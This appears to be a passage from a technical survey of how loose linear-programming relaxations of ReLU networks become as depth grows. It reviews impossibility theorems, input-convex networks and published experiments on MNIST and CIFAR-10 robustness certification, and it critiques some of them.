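On the unit square, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to reach (1 + x₁ − x₂)/2. The output can then reach (1 + x₁ + x₂)/2, which is 3/2 at the corner (1, 1), but the true maximum is 1. The replacements never loosened the bounds, so the relaxation of the original network cannot have been exact either.

A joint hull avoids the error because it can bound the ReLU's output using x₂ as well as the difference x₁ − x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1, the true output satisfies ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ to both sides gives an upper bound of 1. Mao and colleagues extend this to a network that computes the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another. Joint hulls bound that network exactly without case splits. Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation must go through 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases,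 which is 512 for ten inputs.

The impossibility theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the result hold for every box. On the unit square alone, a small addition to the network makes the upper bound exact. If h is the network's output, we can replace it with h − ReLU(h − 1). This leaves the function unchanged because the true value of h never exceeds 1, but the linear program must now subtract at least h − 1, which lowers its upper bound to 1. On the smaller square with both inputs between 0 and 1/2, the added neuron is always off, and the program returns an upper bound of 3/4, although the true maximum is 1/2.

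Mao and colleagues prove a general theorem of this fixed-region kind. For any network f and any input region, some network computes the same values on that region and has exact bounds under joint hulls. Their construction clips the output at its true minimum m and true maximum n. In fact, even interval arithmetic is exact if we apply the two clips in sequence:

n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(f − m)).

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer ReLU lies between 0 and n − m, and the result lies between m and n. Baader and colleagues use the same nesting to build step functions with exact interval bounds. Using this construction for verification would be circular, because we would need to know m and n to build the network.

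Bounds can be nearly exact even when exact bounds are impossible. Baader and colleagues recall an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any positive tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. The maximum of two inputs can therefore be verified almost exactly if we can choose the network, but a verifier usually has to use the existing weights of a trained network.

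### Quantifying looseness in a given network

In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) studies how the looseness of the relaxation depends on a network's weights, width and number of layers. The analysis uses a general algorithm, IBP-Lin, that covers both interval arithmetic and bound propagation. At each layer, IBP-Lin can compute one box of bounds by interval arithmetic and another from linear limits on the neurons, then keep their intersection. Tang concludes that tightness can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network.

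Bound propagation uses only one lower bound per neuron, so the analysis does not isolate the loss due to the triangle relaxation. Tang also describes the paper as preliminary. It supports examining the weights as well as depth, and the next result shows that the signs of the weights can be decisive.

### Networks on which the linear program is exact at any depth

In an input-convex network, the weights between hidden layers and from the last hidden layer to the output are all nonnegative. The weights on the original inputs may have either sign, and the inputs may feed directly into any layer. The sign restriction makes the output a convex function of the input. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026) prove in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* that the LP relaxation finds the exact minimum of such a network over a box, whatever its depth.

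The proof compares a relaxed solution with the true computation for the same input, one layer at a time. In the first hidden layer, the pre-activation values are exact, and the constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 keep each relaxed output at or above the true one. The next layer multiplies these outputs by nonnegative weights, so its relaxed pre-activation values are also at or above the true values. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the same holds for that layer's outputs. This argument repeats for each layer up to the network's output, so no relaxed solution has an output below the true output for its input. The true computation is also a solution of the linear program, so the two minima are equal.

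The argument does not use the sloping upper side of the triangle, so the minimum remains exact for any valid pre-activation bounds, however loose. In the previous section's chain, by contrast, the error grew even though the bounds were exact at every step.

The argument fails when weights are negative, because a negative weight turns an overestimate in one layer into an underestimate in the next. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira illustrate this with two networks, one ordinary and one input-convex, trained to approximate x² between −2 and 2. Each has two hidden layers of four neurons. The linear program returns values well below the ordinary network's output, but it matches the input-convex network's output at every point they test.

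The linear program can overestimate a network's maximum even when all the hidden weights are positive, because the relaxation allows ReLU outputs above their true values and these increase the objective. For example, the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is input-convex, so the linear program finds its exact minimum of 0 on the unit square. Its true maximum there is 1, but the linear program gives 3/2.

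This error grows with depth if we extend the network to more inputs between 0 and 1. Let each new step compare the largest value so far, h, with the next input v by computing v + ReLU(h − v). Suppose the linear program's upper bound on h is u. Its bounds on h − v are then −1 and u, and the triangle limits the next output to

v + u(h − v + 1)/(u + 1).

This expression is largest at h = u and v = 1, where it equals u + 1/(u + 1). Starting from u = 1 for one input, the upper bound grows to 1.5 for two inputs, 1.9 for three and about 3.79 for ten. It grows without limit, because each step adds 1/(u + 1), which would stay above some fixed positive number if u were bounded. The true maximum stays at 1 and the LP minimum at exactly 0.

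Much of this growth comes from the pre-activation bounds. The true range of h − v is always from −1 to 1. If we give the linear program those exact bounds, the upper bound rises from 1.5 to 1.75 and then approaches 2. The errors from the triangles therefore add up to at most 1 when the bounds are exact, and the total grows without limit because the bounds are loose.

A convex function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner, but a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. The exact upper envelope that Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira construct requires the network's value at all of them. This is practical for ten inputs, which give 1,024 corners, but not for an image with hundreds of pixels.

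The exactness theorem also has limited use for local robustness. A verifier minimises the difference between two class scores, and even if both scores come from input-convex networks, the subtraction gives one of them a negative weight. The theorem applies if the difference itself is the output of an input-convex network, but then the inputs for which the rival class wins or ties must form a convex region, which severely restricts the classifier. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira intended the theorem for planning problems in which a trained network replaces an unknown cost or response.

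### From constructed networks to trained ones

The negative theorems show that tightening the relaxation of each layer cannot give exact bounds for every network, and neither can using a window that covers a fixed share of the layers. A complete verifier must also split cases or use constraints that connect the whole network.

These results do not estimate how often this problem occurs in trained networks. In each construction, the set of values the first part can reach has a hole, and the second part has its lowest or highest output inside that hole. A trained network can have similar holes, but training isn't designed to place the network's lowest margin there. If the margin at the impossible points is no lower than at the real ones, the relaxation may admit many impossible points without changing the bound much.

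The theorems also fix an input region first and then choose a network that is bad for it, while a verifier is given a network and checks a region around a particular image. If no neuron has a pre-activation value of exactly zero at that image, a small enough region leaves every neuron stable, and the linear program is exact at any depth. As the region grows, neurons become unstable and the relaxation can begin to lose precision. How quickly the loss becomes large enough to block a proof depends on the trained weights, and researchers have to measure it by comparing relaxed bounds with true minima on the same networks.

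## Experiments that vary depth in random and small networks

To measure the effect of depth alone, an experimenter would add layers to a network, keep everything else the same, and compare the LP bound with the true minimum at each depth. This is hard because a new layer also changes the size of the output, adds neurons that may be unstable, and is affected by any looseness in the bounds of earlier layers. Published experiments control for some of these side effects but not others, and several measure something other than the LP bound.

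### Linear and semidefinite bounds as layers are added

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, built random networks with five inputs, five outputs and one to six hidden layers of ten neurons each, with weights drawn from a normal distribution. For each depth they computed the LP bound and the bound from a semidefinite relaxation, a convex relaxation that also constrains products of neuron values and takes more computation. Both are upper bounds on a quantity that must be at most 0 for the property to hold, so a smaller bound is tighter.

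| Hidden layers | LP bound | Semidefinite bound | LP bound ÷ semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 4.70 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 46.29 | 2.42 | 19 |
| 3 | 626.96 | 36.29 | 17 |
| 4 | 5,229.32 | 179.79 | 29 |
| 5 | 37,625.91 | 628.78 | 60 |
| 6 | 326,743.55 | 3,245.41 | 101 |

The LP bound grows about 32,000-fold, but part of this growth is unrelated to relaxation. If the weights are standard normal, as in the paper's other random networks, the typical size of a value grows by a factor of about √5, or 2.2, with each layer, because each neuron sums ten terms and ReLU removes about half of their squared size. The true maximum should therefore tend to grow with depth as well.

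Growth of this kind does not change what a verifier can prove. In a network without bias terms, doubling the weights of one layer doubles every later value, both in the network and in its relaxations, so the relaxation gap and the true margin both double.

The ratio in the last column of the table avoids this problem, because a change of scale multiplies both bounds by the same factor. It still rises from about 2 to about 101. Anderson and colleagues do not give the true maximum, but it cannot exceed the semidefinite bound, so the LP bound's error is at least the difference between the two bounds. This error is at least 54 per cent of the LP bound with one hidden layer, and at least 99 per cent with six.

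Anderson and colleagues also varied the number of inputs, using networks with one layer of 100 neurons before the five outputs. With normally distributed weights, going from 5 inputs to 100 raised the LP bound from 126.93 to 2,184.94. The semidefinite bound rose roughly in proportion, and the ratio of the LP bound to the semidefinite bound stayed between about 5 and 8. With weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the ratio rose from 2 to 12 at 80 inputs, then fell to 4 at 100.

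That last drop suggests that results can vary considerably from one random network to the next. The depth table doesn't measure this variation, since it gives one value per depth and no spread over repeated draws. Its semidefinite bound even falls when the second layer is added. Every bound in the table is positive, so neither relaxation proves the property at any depth, and the table has no case where adding a layer made a successful proof fail.

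Anderson and colleagues then tried to tighten the LP bound by splitting the input region in two and bounding each half separately. They used the weights of one first-layer neuron to make the split, so that this neuron was stable in each half. The split tightened the bound by 31 per cent with one hidden layer, 3 per cent with two, and less than 0.01 per cent with three or more. They attribute the decline to errors that compound because the relaxation treats each ReLU independently. The choice of neuron may also have contributed, because their rule for finding the best neuron applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. For deeper networks, they used a substitute objective that they picked partly at random.

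### The claim of exponential growth

Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Cost of Relaxation* that the error of the LP relaxation grows exponentially with depth and linearly with the perturbation radius. They call the relaxation "complete, but unsound" because it admits every output of the network and some impossible ones. In the usual terminology, it is sound but incomplete.

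They replace every ReLU with the sloping upper side of its triangle, y = q(x − L), where the slope q is U/(U − L), so the whole network becomes a single linear function. The error they study is the largest difference, over all output scores, between this linearised network and the original at the same input. They do not measure the LP bound itself.

The linearised network is one of the solutions that the LP relaxation allows, so its error at any input in the region is a lower bound on the worst error among all relaxed solutions. Papamichail and colleagues evaluate this error at the zero input, where the linearised output is a sum with one term per layer. Each term multiplies that layer's constants and lower bounds by the scaled weights (each weight times the slope q of its neuron) of all later layers. They argue that the sum grows exponentially with depth when every scaled weight is at least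 1 in absolute value.

This argument fails because weights of opposite sign can cancel. For example, a matrix of scaled weights with rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2) maps two values s and t to 2(s + t) and −2(s + t). These add up to zero, so applying the matrix again gives zero for both outputs, even though every entry has absolute value 2. The error may still grow through other terms in the sum, but the size of the individual weights does not guarantee it.

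The experiment by Papamichail and colleagues also never meets the condition. They generated 30 random networks, with 1 to 30 hidden layers, 100 inputs and ten outputs. Each layer had a random width between 2 and 100, and all weights and constants were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Because the slope q is less than 1 for every unstable neuron, the scaled weights of these neurons are always smaller than 1 in absolute value. Values can still grow, because a neuron with 50 inputs adds up 50 terms.

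They plotted the average error on a logarithmic scale, along with their lower and upper bounds on the worst error, and interpreted the result as exponential growth. The scale of the weights alone would produce much of this growth. The typical size of a value grows by a factor of about 2.9 in a layer of 51 neurons, the average width here, so an error that stayed at the same percentage of the output would also grow exponentially.

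Papamichail and colleagues anticipate this objection and divide the average error by the upper end of the output interval from interval arithmetic. The ratio still rises, roughly linearly with depth. They justify the divisor with a proposition that interval arithmetic gives the smallest interval containing the network's outputs. This is false for networks with several layers, as the earlier network whose output is always zero shows. The divisor therefore also becomes looser with depth, and the experiment does not measure this effect.

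The average has a more serious problem. The pre-activation bounds are valid for inputs within 0.025 of zero, but the 100,000 test inputs come from the much larger box in which each coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The chance that all 100 coordinates of a random input fall within 0.025 of zero is about 10⁻¹⁶⁰, so the bounds may be wrong at almost every test input. For example, when a neuron's value exceeds U, the sloping line lies below ReLU, and the LP relaxation would not allow the linearised output. The lower bound at the zero input does not have this problem, because zero lies inside the region where the bounds are valid.

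### Why the linearised network is a poor guide to the LP bound

Even without these faults, the experiment would not show how the relaxation gap grows. The worst error among all relaxed solutions is an upper bound on both the gap and the error of the linearised network, but neither of these two quantities bounds the other.

A single ReLU with an input between −1 and 1 has a linearisation error of 1/2 at x = 0 but no gap, because the triangle relaxation is exact for one neuron.

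The opposite happens in the earlier chain, where each step computes ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) and should return u unchanged. Linearising both neurons gives

(1 + u)/2 − (1 − u)/2 = u,

so the linearised network is exact at every depth. But the LP bound is wrong by about 1.85 after ten steps, because the linear program can put one neuron in each step on the upper side of its triangle and the other on the lower side.

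Papamichail and colleagues prove that, for a fixed input, a linear objective has an optimum in which every neuron is on either the upper or the lower side. With N unstable neurons, this leaves up to 2ᴺ combinations. The linearised network is the combination that uses the upper side everywhere, and a program that minimises a margin need not arrive at it.

### Growth with the input radius

Papamichail and colleagues measured the effect of the radius on two trained networks. One classifies MNIST digits with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, and the other classifies Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They picked one image per class, increased the radius of the region around it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and tested 10,000 random inputs from each region. The bounds hold for these inputs because they lie inside the region. The average error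 grew roughly linearly with the radius for every class.

The geometry of the triangle explains this growth, at least for the single-layer network. Suppose a first-layer neuron has the value c at the original image and its weights have absolute values that sum to s. At radius ρ its bounds are c − ρs and c + ρs, so it becomes unstable once ρs exceeds the absolute value of c. Substituting these bounds into −L·U/(U − L), the largest error of the triangle, gives

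ρs/2 − c²/(2ρs).

The second term shrinks as ρ grows, so the error becomes nearly proportional to the radius. At small radii, the neuron is stable and the error is zero.

Papamichail and colleagues also counted how often the linearised network chose a different class from the original. This share jumped at a radius that depended on the class and approached 1 at a radius of 0.5 or more. The share does not measure how many images a verifier would fail to certify, because a verifier does not classify images with the linearised network. The larger radii are also of little interest for robustness. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at a radius of 0.5 the region around every image contains the same uniformly grey image. The network assigns that image one class, so it cannot be robust around images it assigns to the other nine.

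### Separating the relaxation from its pre-activation bounds

A deeper network can have a worse LP bound because it has more triangles or because loose pre-activation bounds make the later triangles larger. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) includes a comparison that helps separate these causes. Chiu and Zhang trained three MNIST networks on adversarial examples. The networks had four, six and nine hidden layers, with 100 neurons in each layer. They then bounded the margin for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, limiting the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel.

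Their strongest linear method solves linear programs to get pre-activation bounds for every hidden neuron. They compared it with a less compute-intensive version of the semidefinite relaxation, which they ran both with those bounds and with none.

Without pre-activation bounds, the semidefinite method became loose at six layers and was looser than the linear program at nine. When both methods used the same bounds, the semidefinite method remained clearly tighter at all three depths. The semidefinite relaxation can therefore also loosen as layers are added, as the ordinary LP relaxation does, and good intermediate bounds can matter more than the choice of relaxation. Since the linear program was looser even with identical bounds, part of its error comes from how it represents the ReLUs.

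This design also bounds the LP gap without solving the exact problem. The true minimum lies between the semidefinite lower bound and the lowest margin found by a gradient attack. Chiu and Zhang report that the semidefinite bound was much closer to the attack's margin than the LP bound was, so most of the distance between the LP bound and the attack's margin must be relaxation error.

The gap can be large even in a network with few layers. Chiu and Zhang also tested an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, on 1,000 images that it classified correctly. At a Euclidean radius of 1, the attack failed on 774 images. The semidefinite method with pre-activation bounds certified 762, but the linear program certified only 209. Training also differs from one network to the next, so comparing three networks of different depths cannot isolate the effect of depth on the gap.

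Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, varied the pre-activation bounds in fixed networks. They repeatedly shrank an input region centred on the point where the output is lowest. At each size they computed an LP bound twice, once after tightening only the input limits and once after also recomputing all the pre-activation bounds. Recomputing gave tighter results, and it helped more on a deep network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system than on a shallower one that predicts vehicle collisions. Within each network, the two calculations differed only in the pre-activation bounds, but the comparison between networks is weaker evidence because they differ in more than depth.

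### Keeping the margin fixed

The same paper introduced PCAMNIST, a set of test problems in which Bunel and colleagues vary the number of inputs, layer width, depth and margin one at a time. The base network has ten inputs and four hidden layers of 25 neurons, and the property to prove is true with a margin of 1,000. None of the other depth experiments fixes the true margin in this way.

Bunel and colleagues measured how long complete verifiers took, with a limit of two hours per property. Runtime reflects the relaxation gap only indirectly. If the true minimum is 1,000, a branch-and-bound verifier can finish without splitting only if the gap is below 1,000. A deeper network also has larger linear programs and more neurons to split on, so verification can take longer even if the gap does not grow.

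The margin is fixed in absolute terms, so its relative size depends on the scale of the network's outputs. If a deeper network's outputs are ten times as large, a margin of 1,000 is only a tenth as large relative to them, and this alone makes the property harder to prove.

Runtimes rose with the number of inputs and with layer width, and properties with small margins took much longer than those with large ones. The trends were similar for all the solvers, which Bunel and colleagues took as a sign that some properties are hard whatever the method. They attribute the effect of width to the larger number of ReLUs but draw no conclusion about depth. Adding a layer to the base network also adds 25 ReLUs, so a deeper network could take longer because it has more neurons. A fairer test would compare eight layers of 25 neurons with four layers of 50, since both networks have 200 hidden neurons.

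## Comparisons on trained shallow and deep convolutional networks

Most of the networks in these depth experiments are fully connected, so each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image and many neurons share one set of weights, called a filter. Each neuron still computes a weighted sum followed by ReLU, so both encodings apply unchanged. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, gives LP bounds for shallow, wide and deep convolutional networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years to compute. It also includes a theorem that limits how tight such bounds can be.

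### One limit for primal and dual methods

Many verifiers solve the dual problem instead of minimising the margin over the triangles. They keep the ReLU but allow the network's equations to be violated with a penalty, then search for the penalties that give the best bound.

The earlier network that subtracts ReLU(x) from itself shows how this works. Its output is always 0 for x between −1 and 1, and the LP relaxation gives a lower bound of −1/2. We give each neuron its own copy of the input, z₁ and z₂, both between −1 and 1, and charge for any difference between a copy and x:

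ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + p(z₁ − x) + q(z₂ − x).

In the real network, both copies equal x, so the penalty terms are zero and the expression equals the output. Its minimum over z₁, z₂ and x is therefore a lower bound on the output for any multipliers p and q.

The best dual bound is −1/2, the same as the LP relaxation's, even though this dual does not use the triangle relaxation. The terms for the second neuron, −ReLU(z₂) + q·z₂, equal −q at z₂ = −1 and q − 1 at z₂ = 1. The smaller of these is highest at q = 1/2, where both are −1/2. Setting p = −1/2 makes the remaining terms contribute 0, and no other multiplier value can raise their minimum above 0.

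This holds generally because, once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, we can minimise over each neuron separately, and each of these problems is linear in z and ReLU(z). A linear function has the same minimum over the graph of ReLU as over the triangle around it, so keeping the exact ReLU does not tighten the bound. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), by Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, had already proved this for ReLU networks. Salman and colleagues extended it to other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max pooling with disjoint windows, and proved that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value.

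All these methods therefore share a limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. The dual still has a practical advantage, since any feasible values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so a verifier can stop optimizing them at any time.

The barrier applies to methods that use the same pre-activation bounds and relax each activation function over the box those bounds define. For ReLU, the best such relaxation is the set of separate triangles, which Salman and colleagues call the optimal layerwise relaxation. "Optimal" has a narrower meaning here than in the theorems of Mao and colleagues, whose joint hulls can be tighter than separate triangles and so can overcome this barrier.

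### Three ways to compute the bound

Salman and colleagues compared three procedures to find how far existing methods are from the best possible bound, and how far that bound is from the true value. A theorem about the bound does not establish either gap.

- LP-GREEDY uses no LP solver. It sets the prices by a fixed rule in one backward pass, following an algorithm by Wong and Kolter, and obtains both the pre-activation bounds and the margin bound this way. It is equivalent to bound propagation with the lower limit y ≥ Ux/(U − L), a line through the origin parallel to the upper side of the triangle.
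- LP-LAST takes its pre-activation bounds from LP-GREEDY but solves the final linear program for the margin exactly.
- LP-ALL solves linear programs for the lower and upper bound of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then for the margin.

LP-ALL gives the tightest bound available within the framework, but it requires a very large amount of computation. Salman and colleagues estimate that they solved around 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, at roughly seven seconds each. Programs for neurons in later layers took longer because they include all the earlier layers.

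### Certified radii on convolutional networks

For the convolutional networks, Salman and colleagues looked for the minimum adversarial distortion, the largest radius at which an image has no adversarial example. They ran each verifier and a gradient attack at different radii to find the largest radius the verifier could certify and the smallest at which the attack succeeded. The true distortion lies between the two.

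The comparisons used MNIST and CIFAR-10; the latter is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks came from three families, called Small, Wide-k and Deep-k. Small has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters. Wide-k has two convolutional layers with 4k and 8k filters. Deep-k has k convolutional layers with 8 filters followed by k with 16, so Deep-1 has two convolutional layers and Deep-2 has four. In all three families, fully connected layers follow the convolutional layers.

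Each cell below gives the mean LP-ALL radius and the mean attack radius, in thousandths, with the attack radius divided by the LP-ALL radius in brackets. "LP-based" training adjusts the weights to improve the bound from LP-GREEDY, and "adversarial" training uses images produced by an attack. A dash means the paper has no result.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Normal training | Adversarial training | LP-based training |
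|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Small | 2 | 18.9–52.7 (2.79) | 85.9–155.2 (1.81) | 160.8–226.7 (1.41) |
| MNIST, Wide-1 | 2 | 16.9–39.6 (2.34) | 91.8–142.9 (1.56) | 122.6–183.7 (1.50) |
| MNIST, Wide-8 | 2 | 13.4–47.8 (3.58) | 77.7–181.1 (2.33) | — |
| MNIST, Deep-1 | 2 | 19.6–44.8 (2.29) | 100.2–166.4 (1.66) | 142.9–184.2 (1.29) |
| MNIST, Deep-2 | 4 | 8.8–43.3 (4.95) | 112.8–185.7 (1.65) | — |
| CIFAR-10, Small | 2 | 8.5–20.1 (2.38) | 27.6–37.9 (1.37) | 77.8–157.0 (2.02) |
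| CIFAR-10, Wide-1 | 2 | 7.6–14.6 (1.93) | 67.8–115.5 (1.70) | 65.8–122.0 (1.85) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-4 | 2 | 4.6–11.0 (2.37) | 35.5–71.6 (2.02) | 48.5–104.5 (2.15) |

In their summary, Salman and colleagues give a factor of 1.5 to 5 on MNIST for normal and adversarial training, and below 1.5 for LP-based training. The MNIST results also include fully connected networks. For CIFAR-10 they give 1.5 to 2, though the ratios of the means range from 1.37 to 2.38.

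Deep-1 and Deep-2 come closest to a comparison of depth. Under normal training, going from two convolutional layers to four cut the mean LP-ALL radius by 55 per cent but the attack radius by 3 per cent, so the ratio of attack radius to LP-ALL radius rose from 2.29 to 4.95. Under adversarial training, both radii rose by just over 10 per cent and the ratio stayed the same.

The pair does not completely isolate depth, because Deep-2 also has a wider fully connected layer, with 200 units instead of 100. The Wide networks suggest that width matters too. With no added layers, the ratio rose from 2.34 for Wide-1 to 3.58 for Wide-8 under normal training, and from 1.56 to 2.33 under adversarial training. However, doubling the width once, from Wide-1 to Wide-2, raised the ratio under normal training only to 2.61, so the extra units are unlikely to explain most of the jump to 4.95.

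In the same experiment, Salman and colleagues also tested fully connected MNIST networks with two and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons each. From two layers to nine, the ratio rose from 1.78 to 2.20 under normal training, from 1.86 to 3.72 under adversarial training, and from 1.38 to 1.40 under LP-based training. The increase was largest under adversarial training, whereas the ratio did not rise with depth in the adversarially trained convolutional pair.

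The evidence for both patterns is limited. Each mean comes from ten test images, because LP-ALL required too much computation to run on more, and the search for the LP-ALL radius stopped at a tolerance of 5 per cent of the LP-GREEDY radius. For the Small MNIST network with LP-based training, the LP-ALL mean of 160.83 is exactly 1.05 times the LP-GREEDY mean of 153.17, which suggests that the search advanced by a single step on every image. Differences of a few per cent therefore mean little, but the 55 per cent drop is far too large to come from the tolerance.

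### Looser bounds in the earlier layers

Most of the gain in precision over LP-GREEDY came from solving for the pre-activation bounds. On the normally trained Deep-2 network, solving only the final linear program exactly raised the certified radius by 5 per cent over LP-GREEDY. Solving for all the pre-activation bounds as well raised it by 43 per cent. On Deep-1 the corresponding figures are 10 and 29 per cent.

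Better intermediate bounds also helped more in the deeper fully connected networks. LP-ALL certified a radius 12 per cent larger than LP-GREEDY on the normally trained network with two hidden layers, and 25 per cent larger on the one with nine. With adversarial training, the improvement rose from 5 to 31 per cent between the same two depths. We would expect this if loose bounds in early layers enlarge the triangles in later ones.

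The adversarially trained Deep networks are again an exception. The improvement was 6 per cent with two convolutional layers and 10 per cent with four, so better bounds could recover little in either. Even on the normally trained Deep-2 network, where LP-ALL helped most, the attack radius was almost five times the certified radius.

### Why the ratio of radii is not the relaxation gap

The experiment compares the radii at which the true minimum margin and its LP bound reach zero, whereas the relaxation gap is the difference between the two at a single radius. Suppose the true minimum margin at radius ε is 1 − 10ε and the LP bound is 1 − 20ε. The true distortion is then 0.1, and the LP certifies a radius of 0.05. The relaxation gap is 10ε, which is 0.5 at radius 0.05 and 1 at radius 0.1, so the ratio of 2 between the radii does not determine the gap.

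The attack adds an error of its own. If it first succeeds at a radius of 0.15 in this example, the measured ratio becomes 3, although neither the network nor the relaxation has changed. In general,

attack radius ÷ LP radius = (attack radius ÷ true distortion) × (true distortion ÷ LP radius),

and only the second factor comes from the relaxation. For the normally trained Deep-2 network, the two factors multiply to 4.95 for the mean radii, but the experiment cannot separate them. It is suggestive that adding layers moved the LP radius and left the attack radius almost unchanged, since a weaker attack would normally show up as a larger attack radius. A deeper network might still have a smaller true distortion that the attack fails to find. An exact solver could settle this, but Salman and colleagues did not run one on their convolutional networks.

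### How much more the exact encoding proves

They did run one on two small fully connected MNIST architectures, using the MILP code that Tjeng and colleagues released, with a limit of 3,600 seconds. One architecture has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and the other has two of 100. The table gives percentages of the whole test set, counting misclassified images as errors. The MILP columns give lower and upper bounds on the true error because the solver can leave some images undecided. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of images that are robust but that LP-ALL failed to certify.

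| Hidden layers, training | Radius | Errors found by attack | Errors found by MILP | Not proved robust by MILP | Not proved robust by LP-ALL | Robust images missed by LP-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 | 5.78 | 10.04 | 4.26–5.86 |
| 2, adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06 | 6.11 | 11.38 | 23.29 | 11.91–17.18 |
| 2, adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 27.22–45.34 |
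| 1, adversarial | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 | 60.14 | 29.33–45.78 |
| 2, normal | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 | 13.48 | 26.41 | 12.93–16.25 |
| 2, normal | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 17.03–45.27 |
| 2, normal | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 | 94.04 | 97.95 | 3.91–44.58 |
| 2, LP-based | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 2.79 |
| 2, LP-based | 0.2 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 1.17 |
| 2, LP-based | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 0.32 |
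| 2, LP-based | 0.4 | 81.85 | 83.17 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 0.45 |

The MILP solver finished within the time limit only on the networks with LP-based training. On the normally trained network at radius 0.05, it left about 41 per cent of the images undecided. Unfinished runs can still show that the relaxation misses many robust images. On the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers, at radius 0.1, MILP proved about 66 per cent of the images robust, while LP-ALL proved only 38 per cent. The relaxation therefore missed robust images making up at least 27 per cent of the test set, regardless of how the undecided images turn out.

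Most of this loss comes from the triangle relaxation. LP-GREEDY left 71.34 per cent of the images unproved on the same network. Solving every linear program exactly reduced that by about 10 points, and the exact encoding, which adds binary variables, reduced it by at least 27 more. With LP-based training at radii from 0.2 to 0.4, most of the gain came instead from solving the linear programs exactly, which recovered 4 to 7 points and left at most about 1 for the exact encoding to recover.

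Where the solver finished, we can split the gap between the attack and LP-ALL into errors the attack missed and robust images LP-ALL could not verify. At radius 0.1, these were 1.06 and 2.79 per cent of the images respectively. At the three larger radii, the attack's missed errors made up most of the gap. At radius 0.2, for example, the figures were 2.48 and 1.17 per cent. Treating the attack's result as the truth at that radius would have more than tripled the apparent loss from the relaxation.

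The table compares different depths at the same radius only once, for the adversarially trained pair at 0.1, and it shows no clear difference. LP-ALL missed at least 29 per cent with one hidden layer and at least 27 per cent with two, and the ranges overlap almost completely. The pair is also a poor test of depth, because the network with one hidden layer has 500 ReLUs and the other has 200, and because Salman and colleagues took the first from earlier work but trained the second themselves.

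### The convolutional network with an exact answer

For convolutional networks, the clearest comparison comes from Tjeng and colleagues. On their 4,804-ReLU network at radius 0.1, the exact encoding certified 95.62 per cent of the test images and the earlier LP-based certificate 94.18 per cent. The earlier certificate was computed without solving every linear program to optimality. LP-ALL does solve them all to optimality and would have certified at least as many images, so the loss from the triangle relaxation on this network is at most 1.44 percentage points.

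The network appears to have the same architecture as the Small network in the radius experiment. Its two convolutional layers have 16 and 32 filters, with 4 × 4 patches and a stride of 2. If the 28 × 28 images have a one-pixel border, these layers contain 16 × 14 × 14 and 32 × 7 × 7 neurons. The fully connected layer adds 100, for a total of 4,804. Salman and colleagues' version with LP-based training had a mean LP-ALL radius of 0.161, well above 0.1, which is consistent with a small loss at that radius.

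Network size is a poor guide to whether an exact comparison is possible. MILP took seconds per image on the 4,804-ReLU network, where most neurons were stable, but reached the one-hour limit on networks with only 200 ReLUs. Salman and colleagues also note that MILP's running time depends heavily on how a network was trained.

### The missing deep comparison

Completing the comparison would require an exact result for a deeper convolutional network with the same data, training and radius. No published experiment seems to run both encodings to completion on a shallow and a deep network matched in this way. Salman and colleagues report only LP and attack results for the deeper network, and their Deep-2 entry is blank for LP-based training, the kind on which the exact solver finished.

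Later benchmarks do not isolate the effect of depth. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) applies the LP relaxation to two MNIST convolutional networks, ConvSmall with three layers and ConvBig with six. ConvSmall had no adversarial training and is tested at radius 0.12. ConvBig was trained with DiffAI, which uses certified bounds, and is tested at radius 0.3. Any difference between the two could come from training or radius as easily as from depth. The LP solver also had numerical trouble with the convolutional networks, so the experiments set small values in them to zero before running the LP-based methods.

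Chiu and Zhang write that the relaxation gap is known to generally increase with the number of layers. Their comparison supports this for fully connected networks, but there is less evidence for trained convolutional networks. It comes mainly from one normally trained pair, where the LP radius fell sharply, and one adversarially trained pair, where the ratio did not change.

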